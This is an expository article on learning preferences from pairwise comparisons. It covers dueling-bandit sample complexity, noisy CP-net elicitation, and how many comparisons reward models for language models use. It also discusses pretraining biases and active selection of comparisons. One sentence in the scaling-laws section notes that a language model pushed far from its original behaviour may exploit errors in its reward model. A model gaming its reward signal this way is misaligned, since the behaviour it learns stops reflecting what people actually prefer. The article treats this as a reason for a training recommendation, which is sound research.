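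In *Sparse Dueling Bandits*, Jamieson, Katariya and colleagues (2015) argue that the Borda winner is often the better choice even when a Condorcet winner exists. They imagine a contest between T-shirt designs in which one design beats every other 51% of the time. A second design loses narrowly to the first but beats all the rest every time. The first is the Condorcet winner, although people barely prefer it to any other design, and the second is the Borda winner. They also found that one of their real data sets, from web search, had no Condorcet winner.

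### How many comparisons find a Condorcet winner?

Suppose a Condorcet winner exists and every pair has the same gap Δ. Wang and Ding proved that finding the winner with error probability δ takes, in the worst case, at least on the order of

*N* · ln(1/δ) / Δ²

comparisons, even if the learner knows Δ. This is roughly the cost of one reliable answer for each option.

A knockout tournament comes close to this bound. Take 1,000 options, one of which beats each of the others at least 75% of the time. The tournament has 999 matches in ten rounds, so 999 comparisons would be enough if there were no errors. The best option plays at most ten matches, and only those need the correct result, because it doesn't matter which of two other options advances. For 95% confidence, each match can therefore have a 0.5% chance of error, which takes 43 comparisons per match, or 42,957 in all. Half of the matches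 are in the first round, so the learner can lower the total by using fewer comparisons per match in early rounds and more in later ones. If the number rises from 28 in the first round to 65 in the final, the total is 36,419.

Wang and Ding's method runs tournaments of this kind on groups of options and matches each group's winner against the current champion. It assumes that a Condorcet winner exists and that no pair is exactly tied, but it allows cycles among the other options. The expected number of comparisons is on the order of *N* (ln(1/δ) + ln(1/Δ)) / Δ². The ln(1/Δ) term is there because the learner doesn't know the gap. If the learner knows a minimum for the winner's gaps, the term disappears and the method also allows ties among the other options.

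The winner's gaps can be small in practice. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) uses data on six ranking methods for the search engine of arXiv, an archive of scientific papers. The best method beat each of the others between 54% and 61% of the time. By the repetition formula, a learner that already knew the gaps would need about 3,700 comparisons to confirm all five results with 95% confidence, including 1,440 against the closest opponent.

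Finding the winner sometimes takes fewer comparisons if the other options are compared with one another rather than with the winner. Komiyama and colleagues give an example with four options, W, X, Y and Z. W beats each of the others 60% of the time. X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each 90% of the time. An option that loses to any other can't be the Condorcet winner, so ruling out X, Y and Z leaves only W. Ruling them out by comparing them with W takes 205 comparisons each, or 615 in total. Comparing them with one another takes 13 each, or 39 in total.

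This shortcut works only if a Condorcet winner exists. None of the 39 comparisons involves W, so if W lost to X, there would be no Condorcet winner, but the learner would still choose W.

A learner also has to find the opponents that beat an option clearly. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) shows how this search affects the total number of comparisons, separating those needed to find a strong opponent for each option from those needed to confirm that the option loses to it. If *s* of the *N* options beat a given option with a gap of Δ, finding one of them takes on the order of *N*/(*s*Δ²) comparisons, because a random opponent is strong with probability *s*/*N* and checking it takes on the order of 1/Δ² comparisons.

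For example, suppose a Condorcet winner beats each of 999 other options only 51% of the time. Ignoring constants and logarithms, confirming this directly takes about 10 million comparisons. If every other option loses to each of 150 rivals 90% of the time, the indirect approach takes about 42,000. But if each has only one such rival, it takes about 6.2 million, because the learner uses nearly all of them to look for that rival.

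Saad and colleagues designed a method that works without advance knowledge of which approach needs fewer comparisons. They also proved that, up to logarithmic factors, no method can do better when the strong opponents could be anywhere on the list. In simulations with 100 to 900 options, the number of comparisons their method needed grew much more slowly than that of an older method that first explores and then verifies its candidate.

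The indirect approach saves no comparisons when preferences have *strong stochastic transitivity*: the options have an order, and if *i* ranks above *j* and *j* above *k*, the gap between *i* and *k* is at least as large as either of the other two gaps. The winner is then the strongest opponent of every other option. The Bradley–Terry model has this property because a larger difference in scores always means a larger gap.

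### Borda winners and full rankings

A learner can estimate an option's Borda score by comparing it with opponents picked at random. The option wins each comparison with probability equal to its score, just as a slot machine pays out with a fixed probability, so methods for ordinary bandit problems apply. They find the best option in a number of comparisons proportional to the sum of 1/(*s*₁ − *s*ᵢ)² over the other options, ignoring logarithmic factors, where *s*₁ is the best option's Borda score and *s*ᵢ is that of option *i*.

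Jamieson and colleagues proved that this is close to the best possible if the learner can't assume anything else about the preferences. For at least four options, probabilities between 3/8 and 5/8 and an error probability δ of at most 0.15, the expected number of comparisons is at least

(1/90) · ln(1/(2δ)) · Σ 1/(*s*₁ − *s*ᵢ)².

The number of comparisons can be large even when the difference between two options is easy to see. Suppose the two best of 1,000 options are tied with each other and do equally well against all the rest except one. The first beats that opponent 60% of the time and the second only 40%. Their average win rates over all opponents differ by just 0.0002, so the bound is about 640,000 comparisons for 95% confidence. If the learner already knew which two options were best and which opponent separates them, about 150 comparisons would be enough.

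In the web search data that Jamieson and colleagues examined, comparing two options against a few opponents was usually enough to show which had the higher Borda score. Their algorithm looks for such opponents and can need far fewer comparisons when the data have this structure. The lower bound doesn't rule this out, because the algorithm makes an additional assumption.

In 2015, Jamieson and colleagues could also prefer the Borda criterion because it required fewer comparisons, since the best known bounds for finding a Condorcet winner grew at least with the square of *N*. Wang and Ding's bound grows only in proportion to *N* for a fixed gap. The choice between the two criteria therefore depends more on whether a Condorcet winner exists and which option one would want.

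Ranking all the options can take many more comparisons than finding the best one. Busa-Fekete and colleagues report results for rankings that may misorder two options only if the gap between them is small. With strong stochastic transitivity alone, some cases take on the order of *N*² comparisons. The proof likens the task to finding one biased coin among fair ones, with one coin for each pair of options, so 1,000 options make 499,500 coins. If the gap between *i* and *k* is also never larger than the sum of the gaps between *i* and *j* and between *j* and *k*, the number of comparisons grows only a little faster than *N* log *N*. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions, so a learner that relies on this model may need far fewer comparisons than one that allows for less regular preferences.

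### Regret is not a number of comparisons

Many results on dueling bandits bound the learner's *regret*. Busa-Fekete and colleagues explain that the regret of a comparison is usually defined as the average gap by which the best option beats the two options compared. It is zero only if the learner compares the best option with itself, which gives no information.

This measure suits a search engine that tests ranking methods on its users, because comparing two poor methods gives people worse results than comparing a poor one with the best. In Komiyama and colleagues' example, comparing W with X has a regret of 0.05, and comparing X with Y has a regret of 0.1. The 615 comparisons with W therefore have a total regret of about 31, and the 39 among the other options have a total of about 4.

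Komiyama and colleagues proved that, for any learner that does reasonably well on every problem with a Condorcet winner, regret must grow at least in proportion to log *T*, where *T* is the total number of comparisons. The logarithm appears because a learner that settles on the wrong option adds to its regret with every later comparison, so it has to reduce its error probability to about 1/*T*. For a million comparisons, this raises ln(1/δ) to 13.8, from 3.0 for 95% confidence.

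Another version, called weak regret, is zero whenever the best option is one of the two compared. Wang and Ding's method keeps the total weak regret finite even if the comparisons go on forever, but this doesn't establish when the learner has enough answers to stop. A person answering questions spends time on every comparison, including those that involve their favourite, so the number of comparisons is the relevant measure for preference elicitation.

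### Errors that repetition cannot correct

The calculations so far rely on getting an independent answer each time the learner repeats a question. But a person may remember their first answer and give it again, or misunderstand the question every time.

Alanazi and colleagues replace the repeats with similar swaps. To check an answer about one attribute, the learner asks again once for each of the other *n* − 1 attributes, changing only that attribute, and takes the majority answer. In the earlier flight example, the traveller prefers business class at night and economy class during the day. To check the preference for a particular night flight, the learner separately changes the airline, departure date, seat, route and time. Only the change of time reverses the right answer. If the traveller gets one of the five questions wrong, the vote is still at least three to two for business class.

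In general, at most *k* of the *n* − 1 variants change a parent, so most of them should give the same answer if *k* is small. Alanazi and colleagues proved that the learner finds the exact network if *n* is greater than 2*k* + 2 and, for every swap, at most

⌊(*n* − 1)/2⌋ − *k* − 1

of its variants get a wrong answer, where the brackets mean rounding down. With 20 attributes and at most one parent each, the limit is seven wrong answers out of 19. Each of the 135 comparisons becomes 19 questions, for a total of 2,565. The method therefore multiplies the number of comparisons by about *n*.

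People who sometimes say "I don't know" but never answer wrongly are easier to learn from. The learner has to query the variants only when it gets no answer. With 20 attributes and at most one parent each, it can work with as few as three answers out of 19.

The method depends on the errors being spread out. Suppose the traveller misreads every question about indirect flights and gives the opposite answer. Four of the five variants of a question about an indirect night flight are also about indirect flights, and the vote wrongly favours economy class by three to two.

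A vote among 19 variants is also not always enough if the errors are spread at random. Suppose a person has a 25% chance of getting each swap wrong and always repeats the mistake when asked again. If one of the 19 variants changes the parent, the majority is wrong about 1.6% of the time. About two of the 135 votes would then be wrong, and finding the exact network requires all of them to be right. The learner could add the 171 variants of each question that change two attributes, but more of these also change a parent.

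No method can identify the network exactly if a person answers all 2^(*n*−1−*k*) swaps for one table row wrongly, because their answers are identical to the correct answers of someone with the opposite preference in that row. Exact identification is also impossible if the person answers "I don't know" to all of those swaps.

With 20 attributes, a row covers 262,144 swaps, or 2.5% of the total, if there is one parent, but only one swap if there are 19. Allowing more parents therefore makes the network more vulnerable to errors and increases the number of comparisons needed.

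A learner that only needs an approximate network can tolerate some errors of this kind. In *Online learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from noisy data*, Labernia, Zanuttini and colleagues (2017) developed an algorithm that learns from a stream of comparisons, some of them wrong. It uses measures from information theory to estimate which attributes are conditional, and Hoeffding's inequality to choose which one to update. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from noisy data* describes a related algorithm that generates its own questions and allows for incoherent answers when searching for parent attributes.

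The outfit example shows why such a learner should wait before it adds a parent. Suppose people choose a red shirt in six out of ten comparisons when the jacket is black, and in four out of ten when it is white. If the jacket made no difference and people chose shirts at random, a difference at least this large would still occur about half the time. If people instead choose the red shirt in 120 out of 200 comparisons with the black jacket and 80 out of 200 with the white one, a difference that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times, so the learner can safely add the jacket as a parent.

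According to Alanazi and colleagues, Labernia and colleagues want to learn a network that represents a group's shared preferences, and they treat individuals' differences from it as errors. Their algorithm provably comes close to that network. But an answer treated as an error may be exactly what the person wants. Collecting more answers brings the learner closer to the group's preferences but doesn't show what that person prefers.

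## How many comparisons do reward models use, and do the bounds explain it?

Developers of language models usually train a reward model, which scores responses, on comparisons pooled from many people, and treat the disagreements between those people as random error. Going by the bounds so far, training one should take an enormous number of comparisons, because responses can differ in far more than 20 ways. But reward models have learned something useful from as few as 7,000 comparisons.

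### From comparisons to behaviour

*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the usual procedure, using OpenAI's language model InstructGPT as an example. The developer first trains a language model on a large body of text (*pretraining*). Existing models then write several responses to each of many prompts, and people say which responses they prefer.

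To make the reward model, the developer replaces the last layer of the pretrained model with one that outputs a single number, the score of a response to a given prompt. If two responses score 1.2 and 0.2, the Bradley–Terry model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers the first. The *loss* for this comparison is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person prefers the first response, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if they prefer the second. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average loss, which raises the scores of preferred responses relative to rejected ones.

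The developer can then use the scores to change how the language model behaves. In reinforcement learning, the language model writes responses to new prompts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the ideal result of this process as

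new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × score),

where β sets how strongly the scores count. With β = 1, a response that scores two points more than another becomes 7.4 times as likely relative to it. *Best-of-N* sampling is a simpler alternative, in which the language model writes *N* responses and the user gets the one with the highest score. Either way, the reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared.

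### The size of the data sets

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano and colleagues used about 700 human comparisons of short video clips per task to teach programs to control simulated robots, and about 5,500 per game to teach them to play Atari games. For InstructGPT (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022), people ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. Anthropic's public data on helpfulness and harmlessness, from the same year, contain about 170,000 comparisons. Meta collected about 1.4 million for Llama 2 in 2023.

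The largest documented sets since then contain few comparisons that people made specifically to train reward models. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) used 15 million pairs from StackExchange, a group of websites where users vote on answers to questions. It counted the answer with more net votes as preferred, although the voters may never have compared the two. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public sources and kept 26 million. About one million went through a first stage, in which people checked some pairs and language models labelled others, using the human-checked pairs as examples. The second stage used only AI.

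| Data set | Year | Size | Source of the preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robots | 2017 | 700 per task | People |
| Atari games | 2017 | 5,500 per game | People |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 33,000 rankings | People |
| Anthropic, helpful and harmless | 2022 | 170,000 pairs | People |
| Llama 2 | 2023 | 1.4 million pairs | People |
| *WorldPM* | 2025 | 15 million pairs | Votes on a public forum |
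| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | 2025 | 26 million pairs | Mostly AI, guided by people |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally don't disclose how many comparisons they use for their current models, or what share of those comparisons AI makes. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 already left out how the company built its training data.

InstructGPT's rankings are hard to compare with the other figures. Each ranking splits into 6 to 36 pairs, for a total of between 200,000 and 1.2 million, but pairs from the same ranking aren't separate judgments. Nine responses have 9! possible orders, so one ranking carries at most 18.5 bits, no more than 19 error-free comparisons could provide. Zhu and colleagues' guarantee for training on such pairs depends on the number of rankings, not the number of pairs.

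### A bound for linear rewards

Zhu and colleagues analyse a simplified reward model. The pretrained network turns each prompt and response into *d* numbers, or *features*, which stay fixed. The score is a weighted sum of the features, much like an additive utility, so the learner only has to find *d* weights. People answer according to the Bradley–Terry model with the true weights. After *n* comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ, the typical error in the predicted score differences between compared responses is at most

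C · √((*d* + ln(1/δ)) / (γ²*n*)),

where C is a constant and γ depends on how large the scores can get.

The square root comes from averaging. With one unknown weight, random errors in the answers partly cancel out, so the squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. With *d* weights, each contributes a squared error of about 1/*n*, so the total squared error is about *d*/*n* and the error is about √(*d*/*n*). Halving the error therefore takes four times as many comparisons, as halving the gap did for a single pair.

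A small error on the compared pairs doesn't yet mean that the learner will choose good responses. For that, Zhu and colleagues multiply the error by a *coverage* term,

‖Σ^(−1/2) (φ\* − *v*)‖.

Here φ\* is the average feature vector of the best responses, and Σ measures how much the compared responses differ in each feature. The reference vector *v* removes features that all responses share, since these can't affect the choice. For example, suppose the best responses stand out by one unit on a single feature, such as admitting uncertainty, and that features vary independently. If every compared pair differs by one unit on this feature, the coverage term is 1. If only one pair in 100 does and the rest don't differ on it, the term is 10, and the learner needs 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee.

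The guarantee holds for a *pessimistic* learner, which lowers its estimate for responses with features that the comparisons cover poorly. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with only four possible responses where a learner that picks the highest-scoring response loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons it has. They also proved that, for a given limit on the coverage term, no learner can do better than √(*d*/*n*) by more than a constant factor.

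Many language models have 4,096 features in their last layer. For an error of 0.1, √(*d*/*n*) gives

*n* = 4,096 / 0.1² ≈ 410,000 comparisons.

An error of 0.1 in a score difference changes the predicted chance that a person prefers one response to another by at most 2.5 percentage points. By the same formula, Anthropic's 170,000 pairs correspond to an error of 0.16 and Llama 2's 1.4 million to an error of 0.05. The data sets are therefore about as large as the formula suggests, ignoring constant factors.

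This agreement disappears once the constants are included. If no score can exceed 1 in size, dividing by γ² multiplies the number of comparisons by 26, to about 11 million. If scores can reach 3, the factor is 490 and the number is about 200 million. The factor grows because people already choose a response 95% of the time when it leads by three points, so a larger lead hardly changes their answers. In dueling bandits, a large gap makes the winner easy to find but also makes the size of the lead hard to measure. Because γ describes the least informative pair possible, these figures are pessimistic for typical data.

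It is also unclear what value to use for *d*, because developers often adjust the whole network and not just the last layer. If each of eight billion parameters counted as a feature, reaching an error of 0.1 would take 800 billion comparisons, about 30,000 times as many as Liu and colleagues used for models of that size.

### How accuracy changes with more comparisons

Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on their forum data and measured the loss on several kinds of test as the number of comparisons grew.

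| Test | Result with more comparisons |
|---|---|
| Spotting a flawed response that looks good | Loss fell steadily for all three models |
| Telling correct answers from wrong ones, such as in mathematics and coding | Loss fell on every test for the largest model, on some for the middle one and on none for the smallest |
| Predicting which response people or an AI judge preferred | Loss soon stopped falling, or rose, for all three models |

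Wang and colleagues also trained reward models on three other data sets of different sizes, starting once from an ordinary language model and once from the model that had already learned from the forum. The table shows the accuracy of the 72-billion-parameter models, meaning how often they gave the preferred or correct response the higher score, after a correction for style. The human preferences come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the responses of two models. The last row concerns preferences most directly, and there 15 million comparisons gave no better accuracy than a much smaller number.

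| Comparisons in the second data set | Human preferences | The same, after forum training | Mathematics | The same, after forum training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 64.8% | 66.7% | 69.9% | 77.2% |
| 100,000 | 65.1% | 66.9% | 72.8% | 78.2% |
| 800,000 | 68.1% | 68.9% | 79.4% | 83.0% |

The three sets differ in quality as well as size, so the rows don't isolate the effect of size. Still, over a hundred times as many comparisons improved the prediction of human preferences by only about three points. Under the linear theorem, the same increase would make the error about eleven times smaller.

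Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, looked at how much the language model's responses improve. Their theory treats the true rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Comparing *M* pairs involves at most 2*M* responses, and the learner knows nothing about any others. Since the best of *m* random draws is only about σ√(2 ln *m*) above the average, the gain in reward can't exceed

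σ√(2 ln(1 + 2*pM*)),

where *p* is the share of responses that suit a given prompt. Even with *p* = 1, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises this limit only from 3.9σ to 5.4σ.

The gain also can't exceed σ√(2*K*), where *K* measures how far the language model moves from its original behaviour. Aouad and colleagues therefore recommend letting *K* grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If *K* grows faster, the language model may start to exploit errors in the reward model, and if *K* grows more slowly, the language model misses some of the possible improvement.

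In the experiment, a reward model with 70 billion parameters made the comparisons in place of people, and smaller models learned from between 600 and 300,000 of them. Aouad and colleagues then used best-of-*N* sampling on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses to each, and recorded the largest gain for each data set. For the smallest model, a curve proportional to √(ln *M*), plus a constant, explained 99% of the variation, compared with 57% for a straight line. The curve also fitted well when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

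If the shortfall shrank in proportion to 1/√*n*, as in the linear theorem, about 80% of the improvement between 600 and 300,000 comparisons would come within the first 10,000. Under the logarithmic law, about half does. The close fit therefore favours the logarithmic law, although Aouad and colleagues tested it only against steeper curves. The linear model assumes that a comparison about one prompt helps with every other prompt that involves the same features, while the model with independent rewards assumes that it gives no information about responses that appear in no comparison. A real reward model lies somewhere in between.

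The experiment also can't separate the effect of more comparisons from the effect of more varied prompts. Every prompt had 300 comparisons, so the smallest data set covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. Spreading 600 comparisons over 600 prompts might have given a different curve.

### Noise, model size or coverage?

One possible reason for a flat curve is that people disagree too much for any model to predict them better. Ouyang and colleagues found that the people who ranked responses for InstructGPT agreed with one another 73% of the time, and that reward models predicted their choices with 72% accuracy. Although these figures are close, the agreement rate alone doesn't determine the highest accuracy a model could reach. If all pairs were equally clear, 73% agreement would mean that each person picks the more popular response 84% of the time, and a perfect model would be right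 just as often. If people were unanimous on 45% of the pairs and chose at random on the rest, a perfect model would reach only 73%.

Later results suggest the ceiling for Chatbot Arena is well above the 65% to 69% in the table. Liu and colleagues' best eight-billion-parameter model predicted 77% of human preferences in the same test collection, and an experimental version reached 80%. The inference to a higher ceiling assumes the public data they trained on didn't include the test pairs.

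Random noise alone shouldn't flatten a curve, because it averages out. But errors that many labels share don't average out, and they may explain why Liu and colleagues gained nothing from another 12 million pairs until they filtered them. After filtering, accuracy kept rising as they added data. A preliminary model overtook the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, after only 290,000 filtered pairs. When a language model filtered the data without human guidance, the average score rose by just 0.1 points.

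The score also depended on how people checked the pairs. Checks by people who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised it by 0.4 points. When they also had search engines, other tools and guidelines for each pair, the gain was 3.2 points. Part of this gain may come from the tests, many of which have a correct answer that a search engine or a working program can confirm, unlike a pure matter of taste.

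Model size also limits accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained reward models based on Qwen3 on the same 26 million pairs, and accuracy at predicting human preferences rose from 65% with 0.6 billion parameters to 71% with eight billion. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, only larger models learned to recognise correct answers. But size doesn't explain the flat curves for subjective tests, since the model with 72 billion parameters had them too.

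Wang and colleagues suspect that the forum's voters and the people or AI judges in the subjective tests prefer different kinds of answers. Early in training, their model relied heavily on length. It was right on 82% of the pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but only 57% of those in which they preferred the shorter one. With more data, accuracy rose slowly on the second group and stayed about the same on the first. The model became more accurate on forum answers but relied less on length, which had helped it on tests where people tend to prefer longer responses.

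How many comparisons are enough depends on the judge. Wang and colleagues used the 72-billion-parameter model to select responses for two tests in which an AI judge compares them with another model's. On Alpaca Eval, where the judge simply picks the better response, the results were best after 600,000 forum comparisons. On Arena Hard, where the instructions ask for concise answers, the results improved until about 10 million.

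Accuracy on a fixed test can also be a poor guide to how well a reward model works in use. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that higher accuracy didn't always lead to better best-of-*N* selection of image captions. Retraining the reward model on the language model's own outputs improved selection but lowered accuracy on standard tests.

### What pretraining contributes

Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons provide at most one bit each, or 175 kilobytes in total, of information about what people prefer, while a network with eight billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes. Nearly everything in a reward model must therefore come from elsewhere, and most of it comes from pretraining. Before training on comparisons begins, the network may already have features for politeness, factual errors and working code, in which case the comparisons only have to show which of those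 features people value.

Wang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. A model trained only on pairs from StackExchange's mathematics section predicted 62.9% of the human preferences in Chatbot Arena, compared with 62.8% for a model trained on pairs from the whole site. A network can learn from votes on mathematical answers that people value features such as clarity and correctness, which it can already recognise elsewhere, even though it can't learn from those votes what a good travel plan or poem looks like.

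The choice of pretrained model also matters a lot. Liu and colleagues trained reward models with eight billion parameters on the same pairs, and the one based on Llama 3.1 predicted 77% of human preferences, while the one based on Qwen3 predicted 71%. This gap is larger than the gap between the Qwen3 models with 0.6 billion and eight billion parameters.

The strongest version of the explanation would be that a weighted sum of existing features is enough, as in Zhu and colleagues' theorem. The evidence for this is mixed. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* describes strong reward models made of a frozen network for images and text with a single linear layer on top. But in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026), a linear layer on a frozen language model with 2.6 billion parameters predicted only about 61% of the preferences in Anthropic's data. Small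 networks that could combine the features in more complex ways reached about 65%. Some of the shortfall is due to inconsistent labels, since Anthropic's researchers agreed with the people who made the comparisons only about 63% of the time.

### How many features matter?

If people care about only a few features, *d* overstates the number of comparisons needed. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, proved that when only *k* of the *d* weights differ from zero, the smallest achievable squared error falls from the order of *d*/*n* to the order of

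*k* ln(*d*/*k*) / *n*.

The learner doesn't need to be told in advance which *k* features matter. The logarithm accounts for the comparisons needed to find them. Similarly, a learner of CP-nets needs about log₂ *n* comparisons to find a parent among *n* attributes.

Yao and colleagues tested this on a Llama model with 2,048 features, training only the last layer and adding a penalty that pushes unneeded weights to zero. The penalty raised accuracy by at least three percentage points. With 800 comparisons, between 4% and 5% of the weights remained, or about 90 features. With 3,200 comparisons, between 7% and 8% remained, or about 150 features. If 150 were the true number of features needed, reaching an error of 0.1 would take about 39,000 comparisons instead of 205,000, ignoring constant factors.

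But the number was still rising when the experiment ended. More comparisons make it possible to detect features with weaker influence, and Yao and colleagues also reduced the penalty as the data grew, which leaves more weights nonzero. When they trained the whole network, the penalty improved accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

Another approach is to count the directions in which responses actually vary. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) replaces *d* in a theoretical bound with an *effective dimension*,

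*d*_eff = Σ *v*ᵢ / (*v*ᵢ + λ),

where *v*ᵢ is the variance of the features in direction *i* and λ is a threshold. A direction that varies much more than λ counts as almost 1, and one that varies much less counts as almost 0. For example, suppose 100 of 4,096 directions have a variance of 1, the others have a variance of 0.0001, and λ is 0.01. The effective dimension is then about 139, and an error of 0.1 would take about 13,900 comparisons before constants.

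This calculation is based on how responses vary, not on what people care about. Dangerous medical advice may appear in so few responses that it adds almost nothing to the effective dimension, yet a user may care about it more than anything else. A low effective dimension means that few comparisons are enough to predict preferences between typical responses, but it doesn't reduce the number needed to learn about rare ones, for which the coverage term is large.

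*Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) splits preferences into 2,048 or 4,096 components, each with its own score. It leaves open whether the last 100 components contain subtle preferences or mostly noise, and therefore how many a reward model needs.

### Preferences that come from pretraining

Pretraining reduces the number of comparisons a reward model needs by making it more likely to learn some preferences than others. Where the comparisons provide little evidence, the model's initial tendencies remain, whether or not they match people's preferences.

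Christian and colleagues measured this by having reward models score every word or word fragment in their vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had trained two reward models on the same preference data, one based on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama-based model to variations of "Freedom". Across ten leading reward models, those based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and those based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. The underlying language models showed the same difference before any reward training.

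Christian and colleagues trained pairs of reward models on identical data, with between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons, to find out how many it takes to remove the difference. In a run with 77,000 comparisons, the two models moved closer together for about the first third of training, then stopped. The difference between models based on Gemma and Llama became small only with about 100,000 or more comparisons. Models based on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000.

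Another research group's reward models, built on Gemma and Llama, still showed a striking difference between the two after more than 630,000 comparisons. The group's training method deliberately preserves some of the original language model's abilities and may also preserve its tendencies. Limited coverage may be part of the reason in all these cases. People who compare answers about code or travel plans rarely choose between love and freedom, so their choices do little to change how the reward model ranks the two.

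## Does choosing the comparisons help when training language models?

A developer could fill gaps in a preference data set's coverage by asking people to compare different pairs of responses. In *active selection*, the learner uses the answers so far to choose which pairs people compare next. Developers usually draw prompts at random and have a language model write the responses, regardless of earlier answers. Theory suggests that active selection should reduce the number of comparisons needed, and in one experiment it needed only a tenth as many. Another experiment found no consistent advantage over random pairs.

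### What random prompts can miss

In *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) proved that a learner that draws prompts at random can fail badly on a prompt it never draws. They assume a response's score is a weighted sum of fixed features, as in the linear theorem of Zhu and colleagues.

The proof needs only two features and two responses per prompt. Suppose there are a million prompts. On all but one, the better response scores one unit higher on the first feature and the same on the second. On the exceptional prompt, the better response scores 0.5 units lower on the first feature and 0.87 units higher on the second. The true weights on the two features are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.87, so the better response wins by the same overall margin on every prompt.

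A learner that draws 10,000 prompts at random has about a 99% chance of missing the exceptional one. If it does, its comparisons contain no information about the second feature, so the best-fitting model puts all the weight on the first feature and picks the worse response to the exceptional prompt. Human error contributes almost nothing to this failure, because the proof makes the better response's lead so large that people choose wrongly only once in a million comparisons.

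The theorem measures the loss on the worst prompt. The learner gets only one in a million prompts wrong, so the result matters most for prompts that are rare but important, such as a question about a drug overdose. It doesn't show that random prompts lead to poor responses in general.

### Reducing uncertainty about the weights

Das and colleagues' remedy, *active preference optimization*, asks about the pair whose score difference is most uncertain. Let *z* be the list of differences between two responses, one number for each feature. The uncertainty about their score difference is proportional to

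√(*z*ᵀ *H*⁻¹ *z*), where *H* = *cI* + Σ *p*ₛ(1 − *p*ₛ) *z*ₛ*z*ₛᵀ.

The sum runs over the comparisons made so far, and *p*ₛ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first response in comparison *s*. The term *cI*, a small constant times the identity matrix, makes the formula usable before there are any answers. *H* measures how much the learner already knows about each combination of features.

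For example, suppose 100 earlier pairs differed by one unit on the first feature only, and one pair differed by one unit on the second only. If the predictions are close to 50%, each comparison adds about ¼ to *H*. The uncertainty is then 1/√25 = 0.2 for another pair of the first kind and 1/√0.25 = 2 for another of the second, so the learner chooses a pair of the second kind.

In the case with a million prompts, this rule selects the exceptional prompt by the second comparison, because no other prompt provides information about the second feature. One correct answer for an ordinary prompt and one for the exceptional prompt then give exactly the right weights.

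Das and colleagues also proved a general guarantee. With *d* features and *T* comparisons, the loss on the worst prompt is at most of the order of

*d* √(κ/*T*),

ignoring logarithms and a factor for the size of the weights. Here κ is the largest possible value of 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)), which is about 22 if score differences can reach 3. The number of prompts doesn't appear in the bound. But for 4,096 features and a loss of 0.1, it gives about 37 billion comparisons before constants, so it can't explain savings in data sets of ordinary size.

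Statisticians call this kind of planning *optimal experimental design*. A *G-optimal* design minimises the largest uncertainty about any pair, and Das and colleagues' rule is a step-by-step version of it. A *D-optimal* design minimises the volume of the region where the true weights probably lie. Both aim to learn the scores precisely, even when more precision wouldn't change which response the learner prefers.

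### Pairs whose order is already certain

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that a G-optimal rule, which asks about the pair whose score difference is most uncertain, wastes comparisons. Suppose the learner is confident that one pair's score difference lies between 0.5 and 4.5, and that another's lies between −0.2 and 0.6. The rule would ask about the first pair because its range is five times as wide. But every value in that range is positive, so the learner already knows which response is better, while the second pair's order is still in doubt because its range includes zero.

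Their design therefore divides the uncertainty about each pair by the size of its true score difference:

λ\* = arg min over λ of max over *z* of √(*z*ᵀ *H*(λ)⁻¹ *z*) / |*z*ᵀθ\*|.

Here λ gives the share of the comparisons that goes to each pair, and λ\* is the best such division. The true weights are θ\*, so *z*ᵀθ\* is the true score difference for the pair *z*. The matrix *H*(λ) is the information that one comparison provides on average:

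*H*(λ) = Σ λ_z *p*_z(1 − *p*_z) *zz*ᵀ,

where *p*_z is the true probability that the person prefers the first response. The maximum picks out the pair whose order is hardest to establish, and the minimum finds the division of comparisons that makes this pair as easy as possible.

Suppose there are only two pairs, which differ on separate features and have score differences of 1 and 0.1. The formula gives about 99% of the comparisons to the closer pair. A design that estimates both differences equally precisely gives that pair about half.

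The learner doesn't know the true weights, so Zhao and Jun's algorithm works in rounds. It first estimates the weights from a G-optimal set of comparisons. In each later round, it uses the current estimates to design the next set, then drops the pairs whose order has become clear. At the end, it repeats all the questions from these later rounds and fits the final model to the new answers. It does this because the proof requires answers that didn't influence which questions the learner chose.

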